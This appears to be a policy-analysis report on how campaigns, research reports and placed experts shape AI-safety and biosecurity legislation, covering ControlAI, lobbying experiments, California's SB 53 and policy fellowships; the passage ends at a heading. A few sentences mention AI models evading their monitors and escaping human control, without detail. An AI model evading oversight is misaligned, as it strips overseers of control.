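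Only some of the eight campaigns are comparable. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary discussion groups that it has supported over 40 years. Three others have usable staffing figures and asked members of the UK Parliament to endorse a specific position. The rates in this table are calculated from lgonza's numbers.

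| Campaign | Names collected | Names per year | Parliamentary staff | Names per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians in 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians in 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs in 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

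ControlAI's results are good, but they stand out less than the conclusion implies. Zero Hour may have collected more names per parliamentary staff member, though it also relied on volunteers. People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI recruited about 46 in 16 months, and the rest of its names were peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The 16 months are counted from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September would lower ControlAI's rate to 75 names a year, or 25 per staff member.

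ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour or People's Pledge. When it started, according to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net-zero target and declared a climate emergency. People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

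The comparison campaigns were chosen for variety from among well-known and fairly successful ones. This holds ControlAI to a high standard, but it leaves out small groups that took an unfamiliar cause to Parliament and made no progress, so the comparison can't show how unusual ControlAI's success is.

Signatures can also represent very different levels of commitment. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an Early Day Motion, a formal statement of opinion that an MP can sign with almost no effort or political risk. The authors rate ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, but that is their own judgement, and signing a general statement is still much easier than voting against one's party. Support can fall sharply too. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has reduced this risk by recruiting from several parties.

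The Big Ask shows that the number of names a campaign gathers is a poor guide to its result. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became law in 2008. But the campaign also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, a coalition of over 100 organisations and a public that already accepted the problem. The assessment concludes from ControlAI's speed in gathering names that funding the group is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. That conclusion requires estimates of how much the names raise the chance of a law and how much the law would reduce the risk, and the assessment gives neither.

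ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, while companies concentrate on the ministers who decide government policy. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but a backbench coalition has to be large or vocal to make up for having so much less access.

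### From signatures to policy

ControlAI's supporters have also acted in Parliament. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign, and on 18 March 2026 MPs proposed an amendment, known as NC12, to a government bill on cybersecurity. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm, and would require the minister to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter of the campaign, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

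In early May the Commons had still not considered NC12, and the government later refused the Lords' call for a similar shutdown power.

On 8 September Sobel also introduced a more ambitious measure, the *Artificial Superintelligence Bill*, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher propose a law in a short speech. Bills introduced this way rarely pass, because the government controls most of the Commons' time. They are mainly useful for attracting attention and showing ministers how much support an idea has.

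Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published the letter. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

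By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed ControlAI's earlier statement, more than signed the letter. The statement asked only for regulation, while the letter asked for a ban, and some supporters may not have been willing to go that far. ControlAI may also have had less time to collect signatures for the letter. Either way, the number of people who sign a mild request is a poor guide to support for a stronger one.

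On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that countries should agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This resembles the letter's request for international action, but unlike the bill, which would bind developers in Britain, it is a principle for many countries to accept. An international principle may suit a government that cannot settle its policy at home. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

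ControlAI can take most of the credit for the signatures on its statement, because it wrote the text and almost no legislator had said anything similar before. It also has a strong claim to have shaped NC12, which it helped draft. It probably influenced Sobel's bill, given his long involvement with the campaign, but he might have come to the issue another way.

The case for its influence on Burnham is much weaker. The letter preceded his remarks, so the claim passes a hoop test, but he could have reached the same position without ControlAI, given what else was happening before he spoke. In the same week as the letter, BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers were calling for new rules after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that AI might escape human control. That month Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to slow down,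 as Global News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*. AI was also improving quickly, and *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports the prime minister's warning that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction".

García Martínez also acknowledges outside causes, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. The campaign may have had an effect by making politicians more ready to respond to such events, but the public record isn't enough to separate that effect from the effect of the events themselves.

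None of these steps has yet changed what an AI developer in Britain must do. Baumgartner and colleagues found that reformers in Washington had little chance when the administration resisted them. British governments usually have more control over Parliament than American presidents have over Congress, so ControlAI's prospects probably depend on changing the government's mind or waiting for a new government.

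### Four experiments with real lobbyists

A field experiment that randomly selects which lawmakers a lobbyist contacts can show what lawmakers would have done without a briefing, which campaign records can't. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four such experiments in two US state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They worked with three lobbyists who knew the legislatures well and were promoting real measures they cared about.

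The first experiment is the closest to ControlAI's method. It took place in a southern state and covered 81 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help military veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues met some of the legislators in their offices and briefed each of them on four randomly chosen bills. A legislative staffer who worked for the veterans' caucus gave others the same kind of briefing. The researchers then checked whether legislators cosponsored each bill, meaning that they publicly added their names to it.

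The other three experiments took place in a northern state and concerned funding for higher education. In two of them, a college's lobbyist asked all the legislators to tweet their support for budget items, but sent a one-page research report only to a random selection of them. In the third, the president of a trade association emailed half of the legislators and did not contact the rest.

| Experiment | Public support measured | Control group | After lobbyist's information | After staffer's briefing |
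|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Veterans' bills, in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| 2. College funding, by email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| 3. Same items a year later, by email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| 4. Student aid, by email | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | – |

The lobbyists' information did not increase support in any of the experiments. The small decreases could easily be due to chance. Sending the report in two successive years did not help either.

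Chance accounts for most of the legislative staffer's much larger apparent effect, a level of support about ten percentage points above the control group's. Some of the 16 bills were much more popular than others, and the staffer happened to be assigned two of the popular ones disproportionately often. Legislators would often have cosponsored those bills without any briefing.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose half of all legislators cosponsor a popular bill, a tenth cosponsor an ordinary one, and briefings have no effect. If popular bills make up an eighth of the control group's cases, support there will be 15 per cent. If they make up a quarter of the staffer's cases, support there will be 20 per cent. The five-point difference will look like the staffer's effect, but it will come entirely from the larger share of popular bills.

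Camp and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by comparing legislators' support for the same bill with and without a briefing. This reduced the staffer's apparent effect from about ten points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1. The effect could plausibly be anything from about minus two points to plus ten, so the experiment does not establish that the staffer's briefings worked. The corrected results for the staffer and the veteran are also too close, given their uncertainty, to show that the messenger mattered. The paper's conclusion that legislators trusted the staffer more is reasonable, but its data support it only weakly.

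An earlier experiment gives more support for briefings. Camp and colleagues report that Zelizer's 2018 study, which used the same staffer in the same legislature a year before, found that briefings raised cosponsorship by about five percentage points from a low baseline and made legislators about 60 per cent more likely to support a bill publicly. So information can change what lawmakers do, at least when it comes from a nonpartisan colleague.

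The setting may matter as well. Camp and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Grose and colleagues, in which lobbyists approached legislators' staff about an education budget item. Taking the staffer to dinner raised the legislator's public support by 12 percentage points, while lobbying in the capitol building had no reliable effect. Dinner gives a lobbyist more time and attention, but it may also make the guest feel obliged to return the favour. That possibility should worry anyone who wants decisions to follow the evidence, and many legislatures restrict hospitality because of it. A campaigner can get some of the same attention over coffee. García Martínez once declined a coffee from an MP to save time, and a colleague later explained that accepting one helps to build a working relationship.

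### Why the experiments and campaign figures differ

ControlAI reports that about half the lawmakers it briefs take its side, while Camp and colleagues found no effect from lobbyists. The results differ partly because ControlAI reports the share of briefed lawmakers who support it, whereas Camp and colleagues compared briefed legislators with a control group. In their study, legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills that the veteran lobbyist was assigned to brief them on. That rate would look like a modest success on its own, but the control group's was higher.

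ControlAI's signatures are better evidence than that, since lawmakers could hardly have signed its statement if the group had never circulated it. But some signatories may already have favoured AI regulation and had no list to join, in which case signing made their opinions public but the briefing did not change them. Making those opinions public can still be useful, because politicians are more likely to act when they discover that they have allies.

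The experiments also tested less than a full campaign. In two of them, everyone received the request but only some received the research, so the result measures the value of adding a one-page report, not the value of asking. A face-to-face request is harder to ignore than an email. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, so it mainly shows that legislators rarely tweet about student aid when a trade association asks them to.

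Briefings probably also have more effect when legislators know little about the subject. Most legislators already have a view on help for veterans or colleges, so one more briefing adds little. Many of the parliamentarians ControlAI met knew almost nothing about AI risk, so they had more to learn and fewer commitments to defend. If this is right, briefings on AI will have less effect as politicians become familiar with the subject and companies give them competing accounts.

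Timing could explain more of the gap. Camp and colleagues studied bills whose content was largely final, and they suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding what to propose and how to word it. ControlAI helped with NC12 at that earlier stage. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on whether briefings can win over many legislators in a bill's final months than on whether they can help one interested MP write it.

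DNA synthesis screening already has support from both parties in the US Congress, so a hundred more signatures might add little. Its supporters would probably gain more from briefing the few people who decide which bills Congress considers, and the nonpartisan staff who advise them. A less familiar danger, such as AI systems that help design new pathogens, may first require a broader campaign like ControlAI's.

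ControlAI plans to expand to every G7 country, so it could run a better test. In a country where it has not yet started, it could invite only a randomly chosen half of the legislature to briefings for the first six months, then compare the two halves' speeches, questions and votes on AI. Members who refused to meet would still count as part of the invited half. Lawmakers talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to the uninvited half, and the comparison would probably understate what the briefings achieved.

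## Supplying research findings and draft laws

Campaigners who brief lawmakers usually depend on others for evidence that the problem is real and for wording that can go into a bill. Universities, think tanks and expert panels supply both. Some never ask lawmakers to vote a particular way and influence decisions only through what they publish or draft.

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues distinguish three ways policymakers use research. Conceptual use changes how they understand a problem. Instrumental use directly shapes a decision, for instance by supplying an option they can adopt. In tactical use, they cite research to defend or attack a proposal they have already made up their minds about.

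The three-day incident rule could involve all of these. A minister might become convinced that incidents matter after reading a study of how often AI models evade their monitors. The agency could copy a reporting form that another industry has tested. A minister who promised the rule a year ago might quote the same study in Parliament to defend it. A citation in the official record doesn't show on its own whether the study changed anything.

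### Two experiments with Brazilian officials

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research findings change officials' beliefs and then their policies. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that includes more than 80 per cent of municipalities. Brazilian mayors have wide powers over local policy, so persuading the mayor can be enough to change it.

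The beliefs experiment involved 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors. Each official estimated how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their own municipality, then used a tablet to bid for the result of one of four real trials. They bid with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and the average bid was worth about $36. Most received the result whatever they bid, so the experiment also shows how less interested officials reacted.

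After seeing a study's result, officials moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards it on average. An official who expected a gain of 20 points and read about a gain of 50 would typically move to about 30. Roughly a quarter did not change their estimates, but officials did not generally discount results that contradicted their beliefs.

They gave larger studies more weight, though less than the difference in size would justify. Suppose an official puts weight *w* on a study and 1 − *w* on the earlier belief. In a simple Bayesian model, the best weights satisfy:

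**w ÷ (1 − w) = variance of the earlier belief ÷ variance of the study's result**

If a study's precision depends only on its sample size, a study with ten times as many children has a tenth of the variance, so the ratio on the left should be ten times as high. The Colombian trial had 10.9 times as many children as the Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. A national American trial was 37.9 times the size of one in Michigan, but the ratio was only 5.4 times as high. Officials gave the small studies too much weight, the large ones too little, or both. They gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica about as much weight as American ones.

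This experiment measured beliefs within minutes, while the other measured policy among 1,818 mayors at a national convention in 2016. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter showed a sample letter, explained what trials had found and handed out a short policy brief. In Peru, for example, a simple letter had raised tax compliance by 10 per cent, and one adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 per cent.

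About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues could not get that figure by comparing the mayors who came with those who stayed away, because the first group may have cared more about collecting taxes. They compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled up the difference:

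**effect of attending = difference in use between the two groups ÷ difference in attendance**

An effect of 10.3 points on those who attended therefore averages roughly four points across all the invited mayors. The smaller figure is the better guide for an organisation deciding whether to hold such a session, because the organisation can't make mayors attend. The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

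The information itself seems to have mattered. Mayors who attended had more accurate beliefs about the letters more than a year later. So did tax officials in their municipalities, probably because the mayors passed on what they had learned. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have discovered that such letters existed. A recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well.

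### Why reminder letters are an easy case

The letters cost little, had worked in several trials and brought in money that the mayor could spend. They threatened no powerful interest. A mayor could also order them without new legislation, so opponents had few chances to block them.

A rule requiring AI developers to report incidents has almost none of these advantages. Nobody has tested it in a randomised trial, its main benefit is accidents that do not happen, and the companies that would pay for it can afford to lobby. The Brazilian result therefore probably overstates what a similar session could do for such a rule. Even when the policy was reminder letters, the session changed policy in only about one in ten of the municipalities that attended. American cities have also often failed to adopt reforms that succeeded in their own trials.

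The closest equivalents in biosecurity are decisions that one official can take cheaply. A university's head of purchasing could decide to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and a research funder could add questions about misuse to its application form. Before the funder could do this, however, researchers would have to develop and test a method of reviewing projects, since NTI found no generally agreed method.

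### Matching researchers with congressional offices

Members of Congress decide what goes into the bills they introduce, though they cannot adopt a policy alone. Crowley and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that tries to get more research into those bills. Its staff ask congressional offices what they are working on and what evidence they need. They then assemble researchers with the right expertise, train them to work with Congress within the lobbying rules, and arrange meetings. Offices can ask for briefs, witnesses or comments on the text of a bill. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 such requests (*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*).

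In a trial on child and family policy, Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to intervention or control groups. The control offices received publicly available research material, and the control researchers received conventional training.

In the following six months, about 23 per cent more of the programme's offices than of the control offices introduced bills that contained research language, and about 21 per cent fewer introduced bills without it. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill, so the programme seems to have changed the wording of bills that offices would have introduced anyway.

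The programme's offices also valued research as a way to understand issues 7 per cent more than the control offices did. The two groups did not differ in how much they valued research for making particular decisions or winning arguments. The 7 per cent difference is weak evidence, because if the three comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 11 per cent of the time.

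Legislators can also cite research without passing better laws. The coders counted calls for new research as well as references to studies and statistics, so a bill that only ordered a study could qualify. A bill can cite a poor study, or cite a good one to support something the study never tested. Crowley and colleagues did not measure whether the bills passed or would have helped any family. They also ran the programme they were evaluating, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the trial.

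Still, the result is more encouraging than those of the state lobbying experiments by Camp and colleagues. The congressional programme began with each office's own questions, at a stage when staff could still change a bill. That may explain the better result, although the studies measured different things.

Some legislators want help from researchers. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of state health policy, all the legislators interviewed favoured more independent research agencies. One wished that academics would get in touch more, so that "our bill ideas were driven by evidence instead of lobbyists".

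### California's vetoed AI bill

California's attempts to regulate frontier AI are a harder test of research's influence, because the proposed duties fell on some of the state's richest companies. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

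The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules. If a model caused death or serious damage, its developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

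Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered large models even when people used them for basic tasks, but left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but said any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Technology companies had called the bill too rigid, and Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* describes Newsom as siding with them when he vetoed it. His call for evidence may therefore have been partly tactical, since it let him reject the bill without opposing all regulation. But he also asked three experts to supply the evidence: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court.

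### What the experts recommended

Their working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report sets out principles that lawmakers could use, without endorsing any bill, and responds to the demand for evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers can use evidence other than observed harm, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. This evidence includes modelling, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, and the history of other industries. Tobacco and oil companies, for example, knew more about the harm from their products than they told the public. AI developers likewise know the most about their own models. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosing their measures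 to reduce risk and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

The report concludes from this that the state should require more disclosure and have outsiders check it, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Newsom had asked for evidence before regulation. The proposed rules would protect the public and also produce the evidence needed to decide whether stricter ones are justified.

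Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure by itself makes no model safer, and mention scholars who warn of "transparency washing", in which publishing information replaces real change. But they argue that journalists, researchers and officials can act on public information, provided there are clear standards and independent checks.

### From report to statute

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

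| Subject | What the report favoured | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publishing the risks, the safeguards and the results of tests | Large developers publish a safety plan, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
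| Whistleblowers | Considering protection for people who report dangers that break no law | Protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but not for contractors |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, and legal protection for researchers who test models | Developers describe their use of outside evaluators; no compulsory audit and no protection for researchers |
| Who is covered | Caution about thresholds based on company size, and an easy way to update any threshold | Full duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue; only the legislature can change the thresholds |

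The report's influence is clearest on incident reporting, where the law adopts the combination of compulsory and voluntary reporting that the experts recommended. The committee's analysis quotes the relevant passages beside the provisions they support. Newsom and Wiener also say that the law follows the report, but both had reasons to present the law as the work of neutral experts.

SB 53 reflects the "trust" part of the experts' "trust but verify" formula much more than the "verify" part, which relies on independent checking. An earlier version required audits from 2030, but late amendments dropped them. The committee says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a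 covered developer.

SB 1047's strongest provisions, including the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, never came back. The report had not recommended them.

A report that covers many considerations can influence the arguments in a debate without deciding the outcome, and both sides of the debate over SB 53 used this one tactically. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that it put the report's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the report's caution about company size to argue that the bill wrongly left out small developers of dangerous models. They also quoted the report's advice on handling security weaknesses to argue for less disclosure.

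### The other forces behind SB 53

Advocates did much of the work on SB 53 that a report can't do. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means that it helped develop the proposal and campaigns for it. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. More than 20 technology and youth-safety groups also wrote to Newsom in support, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, and Encode was one of the main organisers. Funders disagree about whether AI policy needs more research or more advocacy, and SB 53 had a lot of both.

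Federal politics also helped. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the experts' report as a response to federal attempts to override state rules. Meanwhile, the results of AI companies' own tests were becoming more worrying. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and the final version of the report included that warning.

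New York is a rough comparison. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025 without first commissioning a similar report. According to the Assembly committee, the bill also required developers to write safety plans and report critical incidents, but within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. Its maximum fines were higher than California's, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

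The similarities suggest that California could have come up with much of SB 53 without its working group. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections and public access to redacted safety records. But the committee identifies two features that came from the report's recommendations and were missing from New York's bill: a public report on each released model and internal channels for reporting incidents. The comparison is imperfect because New York's legislators could have read California's draft report, which came out three months before they voted.

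The report probably made its biggest difference to Newsom. He had rejected one bill for lacking a scientific basis, and it would have been awkward to reject another that followed the advice of experts he had chosen. This suggests that when an official asks for more evidence, advocates can benefit from helping to set up a review the official will trust, though they should expect it to lead to a weaker measure than they first proposed.

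The weaker measure's effect is uncertain. Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, so the immediate change in their behaviour may have been small. But a large developer can now face a penalty if it breaks the plan it has published under SB 53. In the earlier formula for expected effect, the report seems to have helped raise the probability of adoption, while the reduction in risk became smaller.

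### An idea that came back

The recommendation on outside checks was removed from SB 53 but taken up in later laws. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent assessment, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers.

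Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that SB 813 puts one of the panel's main recommendations into law. But the bill's scheme is voluntary, which makes it weaker than the audits that legislators had removed from SB 53. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them on the grounds that they would create a separate Californian system that could conflict with national and international standards.

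The recommendation for outside checks also had an organisation promoting it. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* names Fathom, a non-profit that advocates on AI policy, as the sponsor of SB 813. Without a sponsor, the proposal could have had nobody to take it forward.

### The International AI Safety Report in California

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, a year before the edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the first edition's 96 experts, and 30 countries and several international bodies nominated its advisory panel. It reviews evidence but does not recommend particular laws, so any influence it has on decisions is mainly conceptual.

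In California, for example, Bommasani and colleagues say they "build directly upon" the international report in describing what AI can do and how it might cause harm. They also use its account of the evidence dilemma to argue for rules that produce more evidence. The Assembly committee then used the same three categories of risk and quoted the same dilemma when it explained SB 53 to legislators.

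This is a documented use of the international report in an official decision, but it does not show that the report changed any votes. The state Senate had already passed a version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. The report probably helped mainly by giving experts and officials a description of the risks that they didn't have to negotiate again. Its ideas also reached California through Bengio, who was one of the reviewers of the state's draft report.

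Such reviews can also keep officials from relying too much on small studies, which the Brazilian experiment suggests they may tend to do. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The committee's analysis cites this as a sign that AI could make dangerous biological knowledge easier to obtain. But no comparison group tried the same task without chatbots, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots helped. Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to consider whether AI creates risks beyond those of earlier tools such as search engines.

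## Placing experts inside government

Advisers and officials usually decide whether a minister reads an outside expert's report, so people who want to influence institutions often try to get experts into those jobs.

Staff choose which papers and visitors reach the decision-maker, write first drafts, and answer urgent questions. Suppose a developer's lobbyist tells a committee on Tuesday that no company could report an AI incident within three days, and the committee votes on Thursday. The research group that proposed the incident rule may not hear of the claim until after the vote, but an adviser on the committee's staff who has run incident-reporting systems can check it the same afternoon. If the agency applying the rule asks a year later what the committee meant by a "serious" incident, the group's campaign will have ended, but the adviser may still be there to answer.

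In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…* that no member of the US House appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill on AI incident reporting, was about to hire the first such staffer. Other offices assign AI to someone who also handles several other subjects, and technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff. The majority party hires most committee staff, so an election that changes the majority can replace much of Congress's expertise.

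### What staff add to a congressional office

Members of the House put their names on bills that their staff write, which makes it hard to tell whether a productive office has a good member or good staff. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, separated the two by following about 2,800 staffers who changed offices between 2016 and 2022. If office B introduces more bills after a staffer arrives from office A, and office A introduces fewer, the staffer probably made a difference. Many such moves together allow an estimate of each part of a simple sum:

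**bills from an office = contributions of its staffers + contribution of its member + effect of the period**

Kao and Ji then compared the more productive half of offices with the less productive half:

**staff share = gap in staff contributions ÷ gap in bills**

The staff share was 49 per cent by this method and about 40 per cent by another that followed offices quarter by quarter. It was lower, at 20 to 25 per cent, for bills that got out of committee or passed the House, where party leaders and committee staff do more of the work. The effect appeared in the same quarter that a staffer moved, and offices did not change beforehand, which makes it less likely that good staffers were moving to offices that were already improving.

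These figures describe a whole team, typically about 13 people, so they do not show that one new adviser can raise an office's output by 40 per cent. They reflect priorities as well as skill, since some members care more about helping constituents than writing laws. Kao and Ji relied on the House's payroll records, so their figures probably miss experts paid by outside charities.

Staff may also affect what a member supports. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, found that members who had exchanged senior aides were more alike in their legislative effectiveness than their other characteristics would predict. Members who had exchanged senior or policy aides also voted more alike. This may be because aides carry advice from one office to the next, or because members who already agree hire from the same circle. In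 the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared staff did not consistently vote more alike.

Kao and Ji attribute most of the ideological gap between the parties to the members, but on less partisan issues staff accounted for about 80 per cent of the difference between offices. An adviser therefore has more room to influence policy on a subject such as DNA synthesis screening, which both parties support, than on one that already divides them. Kao and Ji's study is better evidence of influence than Camp and colleagues' experiment, in which a legislative staffer's briefings had no clear effect. Neither study measured whether the resulting laws were good.

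### Fellowships and secondments

A policy fellowship pays an expert to work in a government office or think tank for a limited time. In a secondment, the expert works in government temporarily while remaining employed by a university or non-profit. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American agencies borrow people this way while their employers keep paying them.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known fellowship for AI and biotechnology. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, describes the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, find a host willing to take them, and then work there full-time for one or two years. Hosts have included Senate committees, the White House, the Department of Commerce and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

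Open Philanthropy started the programme and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class. The grantmaker is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and supports many effective altruist projects. Horizon has since found other donors. Tax records compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that it received $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave 39 per cent of that. Another 21 per cent came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy people in the technology industry, so the records do not show the original donors.

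TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. It accepts no corporate money, and no single funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget. Its 15 fellows for 2026 work for members of both parties. Nine have AI in their portfolios, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, but none lists biosecurity.

Both programmes publish figures on what fellows do next. Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, a claim repeated in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). An apparently earlier profile by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the figure at 100 per cent. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27 per cent, have become congressional staff. The two programmes' figures are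 not directly comparable because Horizon counts a much wider range of jobs.

Neither figure shows an effect on policy. Horizon selects people willing to work for public-sector salaries long term, and many of them would have found a policy job anyway. An office without a fellow might have hired someone similar. Someone can also work in government for years without changing a decision.

Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors about the fellows' work. Seven fellows used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six helped with hearings, and only two worked on bills. One noticed within a month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another called other offices to talk them out of technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes succeeded. Supervisors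 especially valued having a fellow in meetings with lobbyists to recognize false technical claims.

A count of new laws would not include any of this. But Shorr was working for TechCongress and says that the project "did not focus on judging performance". Most hosts took a fellow because of their committee assignments, so fellows often went to offices that already had a reason to work on technology.

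Legislators also weigh expert advice against politics. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarises a survey of congressional staff and science fellows, in which 58 per cent of the fellows said that other considerations outweighed the science. An expert may therefore help a member of Congress understand an issue without changing how the member votes.

### The criticism of donor-funded fellows

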